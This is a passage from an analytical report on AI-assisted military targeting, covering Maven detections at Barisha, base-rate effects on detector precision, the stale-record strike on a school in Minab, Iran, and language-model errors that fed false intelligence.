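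Collecting the missing data can be slow for ordinary reasons. *Point, click, destroy*, an article about Manson's book, reports that a team trying to train a submarine-hunting algorithm discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy resisted before it agreed to hand over the data.

An enemy also tries to make its equipment look unfamiliar. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Livingstone (2026) writes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Iran's fixed bases are much less concealed, which should make them easier to detect. Camouflage causes detectors to miss military objects, but hospitals are in danger from the opposite error, when a civilian object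 happens to resemble a military one.

The overnight retraining in Ukraine shows that developers can fix some of these failures quickly, but the conditions were unusually good. A column of armour on a road supplies many examples of the same objects, and hardly anyone would dispute that they are tanks. Hospitals vary much more. A district hospital may be a concrete block in one country and a row of single-storey huts in another, and in a war zone it may occupy tents or a converted warehouse. Before a model can be retrained on hospitals, somebody has to know which buildings are hospitals, and it is not always possible to tell from the images alone.

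### What a picture from above cannot show

A tank needs its turret, gun and tracks to do its job, so its appearance is strong evidence of its function. A building is a hospital because people treat patients there, but the roof hides the wards, beds and operating theatres from above. An analyst looking at an aerial image may see a large building, a perimeter wall, a generator, a car park and vehicles arriving at all hours, all of which a headquarters can also have.

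Detecting an object is a different task from establishing its military status. After a detector correctly identifies a large building with trucks in its yard, someone still has to work out what the occupants do there, then decide whether that activity makes the building a military objective at the time of the attack. Even a perfect detector can contribute very little to those two judgements.

In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, hired the satellite company Maxar to supply automated detections from many sites. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) lists aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars among the things the software should identify. Most of these objects have a distinctive shape. The software should also identify trends and anomalies. An unusual number of trucks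 outside a building would count as an anomaly, and an analyst might mistake arriving casualties for arriving troops.

A program can correctly label an object as a tank without showing whether it is still in military use. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images, suggested a target and asked soldiers to confirm it. The soldiers agreed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank was a decommissioned one that the Army was using for practice, and the exercise worked as intended. In a real town, the same correct label could apply to a retired tank outside a museum.

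The display can also affect what people can judge. The Maven Smart System puts a yellow box around a detected object on live video, and analysts are responsible for checking the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Maven's early users argued about whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob. Manson told Hendrix that a blob could hide whatever the person was carrying on their shoulder, which might be a weapon or something harmless.

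Imagery can help identify hospitals. Software could search for signs such as a red crescent on the roof, ambulances at an entrance or a helicopter pad, just as a playground can point to a school. A red crescent gives planners good reason to stop and check, but many hospitals have no emblem visible from above, so the lack of one is almost no evidence that a building is not a hospital. If a detector labels a building a barracks because it lacks hospital features, the mistake is one of faulty inference as well as recognition.

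Other information often shows what a building is used for better than a sharper picture would. The Maven map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Those outlines presumably come from stored lists, because a list can record what goes on inside a building. If so, they are only as accurate as the lists. At Minab, where the base and the school had once shared a compound, the reported problem was old records rather than a failure to spot an object. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on its lists.

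### The van at Barisha

The difference between detecting an object and identifying it matters for understanding a 2019 strike, the clearest published case of US forces attacking something that Maven had reportedly flagged.

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. US aircraft attacked a van carrying three men on a nearby road, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and his cousin Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand and suffered serious injuries to his left. He said all three were farm labourers who had finished work at an olive press, and that his friends were taking him home.

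Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, draws on the book to describe the attack. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

The US military said the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots, and Central Command judged the claim of civilian casualties "not credible". The men's relatives rejected this, and one widow told NPR (2020) that the military's inquiry was "an investigation of lies". NPR later sued for the Pentagon's confidential assessment and described its contents in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023).

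According to the assessment, troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. as it approached a junction where US forces had just fought. It turned towards Baghdadi's compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to turn it back. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, about 15 metres in front of the van. NPR calculated that the driver, travelling at 15 miles per hour on an unlit road, had two or three seconds to react. A pilot believed that secondary explosions showed the van was carrying weapons. Investigators could not later establish what the explosion was, and nothing indicates that they visited the site. When the men fled the van, US forces fired at them again.

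An analyst who worked on the assessment recommended a short top-secret annex explaining why the dead and injured men counted as combatants, if the intelligence supported that. Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. The Pentagon apparently never contacted Barakat. An organisation that represents him has receipts showing that he was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. The receipts don't prove what the van was doing that night, but the military has published nothing comparable, and Barakat's account is better supported. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, called the strike a misidentification. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting but, as Shabibi notes, never released the results.

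If Barakat is right, the software made no error. It correctly detected the van as a vehicle, and people decided that the van was hostile from its location, its direction of travel and its failure to stop in time. A more accurate detector would have produced the same detection.

The detection may still have contributed to the deaths, since it alerted armed people who had little time and did not show them who was inside the van. Its effect is hard to judge because the van was heading towards American soldiers, who might have noticed it a few seconds later and reacted the same way. NPR's description of the assessment mentions that troops observed the van but does not mention Maven. The two accounts are consistent if the software raised the alert and people then watched the van, but neither gives the exact time of the detection. An earlier alert could have helped the men if anyone had used the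 extra time to block the road or fire a warning from further away.

### Why most alarms can be false

The Barisha case involved one vehicle. When software searches a whole city, the number of civilian buildings creates another problem, even if the detector is good.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 buildings, 100 are military, so the base rate, the share of examined sites that are military, is 1 percent. A detector that finds 90 percent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 civilian ones raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged sites that are military, is therefore 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent.

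If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of military buildings that the detector finds and *f* the share of civilian buildings that it wrongly flags, then precision equals *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is small, false alarms, the second term, make up most of the denominator. In the table below, *h* is fixed at 90 percent, and only *b*, which depends on the surroundings, and *f* vary.

| Buildings searched | Military buildings | Civilian buildings wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
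|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 300 | 100 | 5% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Cutting false alarms to a fifth is a large technical improvement, but more than half of the flagged buildings are still civilian. To reach 95 percent precision in this city, the detector could make only about five false alarms, or one for every 2,000 civilian buildings.

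The third row shows that the original detector does well if analysts have other intelligence that narrows the search to 300 buildings without losing any of the 100 military ones. Manson told Bateman that, for a similar reason, military officials would accept weaker algorithms in a stretch of sea that commercial ships had been given time to leave, since almost anything left there would be hostile. The argument depends on the civilians having left, and nobody can clear a city of its hospitals in the same way.

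A laboratory test may resemble the last row, because developers often include plenty of examples of each kind of object. The detector then has a precision of 95 percent, and its scores may be well calibrated to that test. In the city, the same program with the same settings is wrong about most of the buildings it flags, without any malfunction. A buyer who saw only the test result would have no warning of these errors.

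Accuracy figures can also hide the problem. The detector in the first row labels 9,495 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, which makes it about 95 percent accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.

The example also assumes that all civilian buildings are equally likely to cause a false alarm, but some are more likely to than others. Suppose that 20 of the 9,900 civilian buildings are hospitals with walls, generators and busy yards, and that the detector flags eight of them. Its error rate for hospitals, which are among the buildings the law protects most strongly, is then 40 percent. The overall rate can still be 5 percent because those eight are a small share of the 495 false alarms, most of which might be warehouses and workshops.

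People can compare the 585 flagged buildings with other intelligence and discard most of them before any strike. If a second source had the same error rates but independent errors, requiring both to flag a building would leave 81 military buildings and about 25 civilian ones, a precision of roughly 77 percent. But a second image program is likely to respond to the same wall and trucks, in which case its agreement adds little. An intercepted call, a list of health facilities or a person who knows the neighbourhood is more likely to reveal the error, because these sources don't rely on the building's appearance.

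### The published accuracy figures

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data in the Bloomberg report, says that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

The corps developed its use of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, according to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Practice targets on a range are a fair test of whether software can find military equipment, but they reveal little about how often it would flag a clinic as a target.

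The 60 percent figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software found 60 of every 100 objects present, which would leave the rate of false alarms unknown. Or it could mean that 60 of every 100 labels it produced were right, a measure of precision that holds only for the mix of objects in that test.

Differences of this kind may explain why reports on Maven's first months seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that, a week into combat trials, the first algorithm used in the Middle East identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Kraus wrote that early detections were wrong more than half the time. The two accounts may describe different places and versions, but both could be true of the same detector. The imaginary detector above, for example, is 95 percent accurate even though 85 percent of its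 alarms are false.

Khlaaf put Maven's average accuracy as low as 50 percent and said that this was not far from flipping a coin. Her concern about using such software for targeting is reasonable, but the comparison is misleading. In the city of 10,000 buildings, flipping a coin for each building would flag about 5,000, of which about 50 would be military, for a precision of 1 percent. A detector whose alarms were right half the time would be much more useful for deciding where to look, though its alarms alone would still be far from enough to justify an attack.

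The 84 percent figure for human analysts covers only the images they examined, and they never examine most images. Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's satellite imagery. Software that is worse than a person at judging each image can still find things that nobody would otherwise have seen, as it did at Barisha. A force that uses it to cover more imagery should treat a detection as a reason to examine the site more closely, because the software makes more errors per image.

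All of these figures are out of date, because image recognition has improved since 2024. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System as a whole performs dramatically better than it did in the exercises of 2023 and 2024, though CSIS gives no recognition rate. The 60 percent figure should therefore not be applied to the war in Iran, but general progress does not show that the software now recognizes hospitals reliably. A more relevant test would use hospitals, schools and barracks that look alike from above, in the region where the force expects to fight and through the sensors it will use there. It would measure how often the software flagged each kind of civilian building as a military target, and what share of its alarms would be correct given how few buildings in a real city are military targets.

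## How outdated records made a school a target at Minab

Officials have told several news organisations that a stale target record led US forces to strike an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. A stale record was correct when an analyst wrote it but became wrong because the site changed and nobody updated the entry. For example, a building correctly recorded as a naval facility might keep that label after a school takes it over. Image-recognition software that labels a school a barracks makes a different kind of error, because its label was never correct.

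### How a true label becomes false

A better detector makes fewer recognition errors, and developers can measure its error rate before anyone uses it. The number of stale records depends instead on how fast places change and how often somebody checks them. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 correctly labelled military sites, one in 200 passes into civilian use each year. If nobody updates the list, the share of labels still correct after *t* years is 0.995 to the power of *t*. About 5 labels are wrong after one year. After ten years the list is still about 95 percent accurate, but a force that struck every site on it would hit about 49 civilian ones. Nobody has published the real rate of change for Iranian bases.

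An old record may also look more reliable than a new detection. An operator knows that a program produced the detection and may be wrong, whereas a trained person entered the record and others may have approved it since. Their work is good evidence of what the building was when they looked at it, but every year it becomes weaker evidence of what the building is now.

Minab is usually compared to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, although that building had apparently been mislabelled from the start. The organisational weakness was similar. In an article on Minab, The New York Times (2026) recalled that George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. The CIA supplied the wrong data, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site.

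### From naval building to school

The school building in Minab was once part of a base belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular military. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in the same compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance to the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which cites CNN. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

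More signs of a school followed. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared, that three entrances now opened to the public, and that someone had marked a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022 further walls separated a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the schoolyard, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (Harici, 2026), another account of CNN's reporting.

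A sports field alone would prove little, since bases have them too. The wall and the separate entrances are stronger evidence, because the building was labeled military only as part of the base. Officials told the New York Times that the building had not always been a school and that they were unsure when the school opened. The Washington Post reported that the school might still have ties to the Guards' navy. Such ties would not have made it a target, because a school that a navy runs for its sailors' children is still in civilian use.

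Analysts could have found the school without secret sources. Albergotti, citing Reuters, notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

### A correction in the wrong system

In 2019, an American analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The tool had no link to the official database that planners use to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

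The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst noticed the building looked like a school and told one other person, and that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated for seven years. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so old imagery cannot be the whole explanation. Correcting the record also required someone to compare the images with the building's label and change the label.

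The Pentagon created the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), in the 1980s, and people still type much of its content in by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, is responsible for it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon's non-public targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still describes MIDB as the authoritative source for target intelligence.

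Each site in the database has a basic encyclopedia number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff at Central Command. The DIA also has many analysts working inside Central Command. Each could easily have assumed that the other was updating the entry, though no published account establishes that this happened.

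The 2019 remark could change the target record only if somebody saw it in the first tool, noticed that it contradicted an entry elsewhere, found out who owned that entry and got them to revise it. The systems were not linked, so nothing prompted anyone to take these steps. A planner who opened the target record years later would have seen the old label and probably no sign that anyone disputed it. The analyst may have believed that writing the remark was enough.

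Outdated records are harder to correct once they have been copied. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the pseudonymous commentator dolos suggests that planners put the whole naval compound into MIDB before 2013, with an aim point on the building that later became the school, and then copied it into a contingency plan for war with Iran. This account is conjecture, but once a plan contains its own copy of a target, correcting the database does not correct the plan unless somebody compares them again.

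MIDB also holds the national no-strike lists. A program that checks a target against those lists can flag a school only if someone has entered it there as a school. If the building in Minab was recorded only as naval, a check against the same database would have found no conflict.

The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which automates more of the work. The replacement is years behind schedule, and both systems are now in use. Analysts also record remarks on imagery in at least two other systems, which have historically not been connected to the official database, according to people familiar with those systems. The revised doctrine acknowledges that no single system connects the many places where targeting happens, and tells staff not to rely on local databases.

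MARS might make a correction easier to pass on, but connecting the systems would not be enough. Even if the 2019 remark had appeared beside the target record, someone would still have needed to read it, believe it and remove the site from the list. An automatic link could also spread incorrect remarks as quickly as correct ones. A safer design would mark the record as disputed and block its use until a person had resolved the conflict.

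The problem was well known inside the military. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was found to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the agencies began updating several thousand outdated target records on the country. Updating the critical ones took more than a year, the Los Angeles Times reports. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea, according to the New York Times.

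### The rush before the war

American planners had prepared targets in Iran for decades, but they had little time for the final checks. Officials told Bloomberg that President Trump's order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finish the target list, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The New Indian Express, also drawing on Bloomberg, writes that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

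Analysts could not update every record in time, so they began with mobile targets and places that threatened American forces. In *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, an account of CNN's reporting, Aydogan (2026) writes that fixed sites had a lower priority and remained largely unverified. This order made sense because it helped protect troops and because a missile launcher's last known position can be useless within hours. The people inside a building can also change, but its record seems safe to leave because the coordinates stay the same. The information on the base beside the school was more than ten years old.

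CNN's three sources said that warnings in the targeting systems marked some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. A senior officer had to approve each addition to the strike list, according to Harici, and commanders approved some targets with flagged records anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that their decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

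The warnings showed only that a record was old, not that it was wrong. If hundreds of records carried the same warning, a commander could not have used it to identify which site was now a school. Instead of checking every record in a few days, commanders could have left fixed sites that were overdue for checks off the first day's list and struck them later, once they had been checked. Waiting would have reduced the surprise, and people and equipment might have left, but a naval building beside a school would still have been there a week later.

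Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, said that intelligence officers, image specialists, lawyers and commanders all remained highly confident that the site was military, according to the New Indian Express. This is compatible with CNN's account if staff took the warnings to mean that the record was overdue for a check, but expected the check to confirm it.

Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is still not known whether this included formal target vetting, the optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He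 also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

Central Command's civilian-harm team looks for risks to civilians around planned strikes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had also reduced it from ten people to one, CNN and Bloomberg reported, although the command later refilled a few posts. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the administration eliminated around 90 percent of the wider mission, which once had about 200 staff. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

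The old team might not have saved the school, because ten people could not have examined more than 1,000 sites closely in a few days. They might have done more in the preceding months by mapping the schools and clinics near bases already in the war plans. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that the strike looks like the kind of mistake the United States had been working to prevent.

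### The strike and the number of dead

The United States and Israel began their attack on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour into the war. But Abdollah Karyanipak, the father of two pupils, told the Washington Post that he arrived at around 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting at the front door when the first missile struck. His sons, aged seven and eight, both died.

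Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as Tomahawk parts. Iran does not have Tomahawks, and the New York Times notes that the United States is the only country in the war that uses them. Other missiles struck the naval base next door around the same time.

Early accounts differed on what the planners had aimed at. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on the approved target list as a factory. Another said the list included an arms depot in the same area, but did not know whether the missile had missed the depot or planners had mistaken the school for it. The New York Times reported that the data the DIA passed to Central Command labelled the school building itself as a military target. United Nations investigators later concluded that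 the missile was meant to hit the building. The evidence that planners aimed at the building is strong, but how it was labelled remains uncertain, since "factory" and "naval facility" may come from different files or from faulty memories.

Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to nearly 200. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths in the first weeks, according to the Washington Post, and CNN later cited a state-media count of 168 children and 14 teachers. NPR reported in March that at least 165 civilians had died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg's June article put the toll at nearly 200, including about 120 children, but its October report (published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*) put it at more than 150, including at least 123 children.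 In November, Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* attributed a figure of "156 or higher" to the Iranian authorities. Iran has no obvious reason to understate the toll, so the lower counts are probably closer to the truth.

### The dispute over Maven

In March, officials and former officers mostly blamed people. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused the error, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the reason. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the Guards' complex was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Staff would normally recheck such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could ask for software to compare old and new images if something seemed odd,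 but nobody knows whether anyone did.

Other early accounts gave software a larger role. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested and ranked targets, and that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. It could not establish whether the school was one of them. A former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Klare nevertheless says the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision, and attributes this claim to Central Command's preliminary assessment.

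These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have "generated" the target by retrieving an existing record and moving it up a ranked list. In that case, the software would have selected the site, but the false label would have come from the database. No published account describes a recognition error, in which the software found the building in new images and mistook it for a naval facility.

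Bloomberg's September report shifted attention from the software to its users. Officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. Zee News reports that in earlier conflicts staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check that each one fitted the operation's aims, while much of that work took minutes with Maven.

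Palantir rejected any blame, saying that nothing showed its software to be at fault and that it was responsible for neither the data nor "identifying intelligence deficiencies". That division of duties is compatible with what the investigators reportedly found. If Maven was never meant to look for deficiencies, staff who counted on it to do so were relying on a check that did not exist. The software could have worked as designed and still have contributed to the strike, because people checked less than they would have without it.

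Nobody has published the facts needed to judge whether Palantir shares responsibility for that misunderstanding. The contract, the training material and the on-screen warnings would show what the company led its users to expect. It is also not publicly known whether Maven displayed the warnings from MIDB and MARS that records were out of date. If it did, the staff ignored them. If the warnings were lost when the data moved into Maven, the design of the connection was partly to blame, even if no system malfunctioned.

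After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. Software might therefore have been able to do at least part of the check that staff had expected. Whether it would have caught the Minab error depends on whether the tools can reach the systems that store remarks like the one from 2019.

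Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than people can and even an internet search would have revealed the school. The point about searching is convincing, but the US military already had capable software in February 2026, and apparently nobody had set it to search for schools among the fixed targets.

AI may also have contributed by speeding up the campaign. If staff had needed hours for each list, they could not have prepared as many targets in the last days before the war and might have had to choose fewer. But the Minab site was probably already on an old list, so a slower process might have included it too. The published evidence is not enough to tell which is more likely.

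### The unpublished investigation

Reuters first reported on 5 March that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible for the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff had known within hours. Trump at first blamed Iran. The military then opened a formal investigation, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, assigned it to an Air Force general from outside his command. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it for further review.

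The military also left out a step that usually follows an important strike. Analysts assess the damage in three stages, and in the third they review all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages were complete within a week, but nobody had ordered the third by early July. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, which is reasonable, since the DIA usually carries out the third stage and its own data was under suspicion. But Cohen's sources said that both could have proceeded at once, and that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not learn from the interviews.

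Outsiders can examine evidence about the site and the weapon. Satellite images show that the building was separated from the base, and fragments and videos point to American missiles. The 2020 audit documents the weakness of MIDB. Almost everything reported about decisions inside the military comes from unnamed officials.

Some of the officials' claims have better support than others. The New York Times, the Washington Post, CNN and Bloomberg all reported that outdated intelligence led to the strike, and Bloomberg and CNN both described an analyst's note in a separate tool. The claim that commanders overrode warnings comes from CNN's three sources. The finding of over-reliance on AI comes from Bloomberg's sources, no matter how many other outlets have repeated it. The officials may also have their own interests. Central Command looks better if the DIA supplied bad data, the DIA looks better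 if Central Command failed to check it, and both may prefer to talk about software or staff cuts. Their accounts shouldn't be dismissed, but confirming them would require the documents.

The Pentagon had not published the report by late November 2026. In mid-October Bloomberg reported that it had been nearly complete for several months and that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed. The defence policy bill from the House Armed Services Committee would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. In October, however, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days would not begin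 until it ends.

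## How language models and scoring systems produce false evidence

At Minab, the false label apparently came from a database entry that people had written years earlier. Software can also add new false evidence to a target record, such as a threat that nobody made or a nonexistent link between a person and an armed group. An analyst who opens the record later may be unable to tell this evidence from a reliable human source's report.

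### Words that nobody said

Developers train a large language model on huge amounts of text to estimate how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. The model writes a sentence by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. This works well for translating and summarising because the likely continuation is usually correct. When a recording is garbled or a document lacks the answer, some continuation is still the most likely, and the model may produce it in the same confident prose.

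A language model can mistranslate a word, draw a wrong conclusion from a genuine document, or invent a detail that appears in no source (a hallucination). An image detector shows a score beside its label, but a translated sentence normally has none. If a word in an intercepted call has two meanings and the model rates one at 55 percent and the other at 45, the analyst sees only a translation that uses the first.

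Good prose also makes errors harder to notice. In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, computing lecturer Simon Thorne describes an experiment in which non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise. An analyst who can't read the language of the source material is in a similar position. Developers can reduce the risk by making a model quote the passage behind each claim, which exposes invented sources but does little for a reader who can't understand the passage.

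The clearest reports of translation errors in targeting come from Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages. Staff could then compare the results with the military's own targeting systems. By March 2024, the military was using Microsoft and OpenAI models nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

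One Israeli intelligence officer told the agency he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The military says someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. But a person's profile shows only who took part in a call and when, and an officer has to take an extra step to hear the audio or read the translated transcript.

In a 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute gave an example from the same investigation. In her retelling, software took an Arabic word for "payment" to mean "payload", which put people on a target list until someone caught the error. People often discuss money on the phone, so this kind of error could affect many people who have nothing else in common.

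According to Mednick and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription and translation model, Whisper, can make up text, including violent rhetoric. The company data they reviewed did not show which OpenAI models the Israeli military used, so there is no evidence that text made up by Whisper reached an Israeli target file. Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

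The Israeli military did not answer detailed questions about commercial AI products. It said its analysts, together with senior officers, independently examine proposed targets, and that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". The officer's account shows that translation errors affected targeting, but not how often. Human interpreters also make mistakes, and a fair comparison with machine translation would need error rates for both on the same noisy calls, which the military has not published.

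### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to The Indian Express, citing CNN's reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The input combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as an intelligence report and sent it out.

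Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the intelligence and found the error. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence came from, responded to CNN's questions.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, so it is unclear whether the chatbot invented an item or misread a real one, such as a pump or an alloy with both nuclear and ordinary uses. CNN also could not learn whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. That may matter less than it seems, since according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior official described the government's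 internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. An unsupported answer in a chat window looks like something to check, but the same answer in the standard format of an intelligence report looks as if an analyst has already checked it. It would be safer to attach the manifest and the chatbot's answer to the report, so that readers could compare them without having to request them.

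The same error could happen with a hospital's deliveries. Hospitals order oxygen cylinders, diesel for generators and sometimes radioactive material for cancer treatment. A chatbot asked whether these goods suggest weapons production might produce a plausible paragraph saying that they do. Officials had a strong reason to look again at the ship because boarding a Chinese vessel risked a war with China, but a single building on a list of hundreds might not get the same attention.

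One of CNN's sources said the ship was not an isolated case and that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. It is much less certain that language models have proposed targets that US forces then struck. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets within 96 hours and that Grok, xAI's model, generated 2,000 of them. But *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, Daitzman's commentary on a sworn declaration involving xAI, concludes that the public record does not establish that Grok selected targets. As with the reports about Maven, "generated" may only mean that the model retrieved existing records, in which case a false target would be unlikely to come from a hallucination.

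### Treating resemblance as evidence

An officer who spoke to the Associated Press also found an Arabic spreadsheet titled "finals" attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students in one part of Gaza. He said it was the only incriminating item in those people's files, and that they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not caught the mistake. He worried that other officers, some of them younger than 20 and under pressure to find targets quickly, would jump to conclusions.

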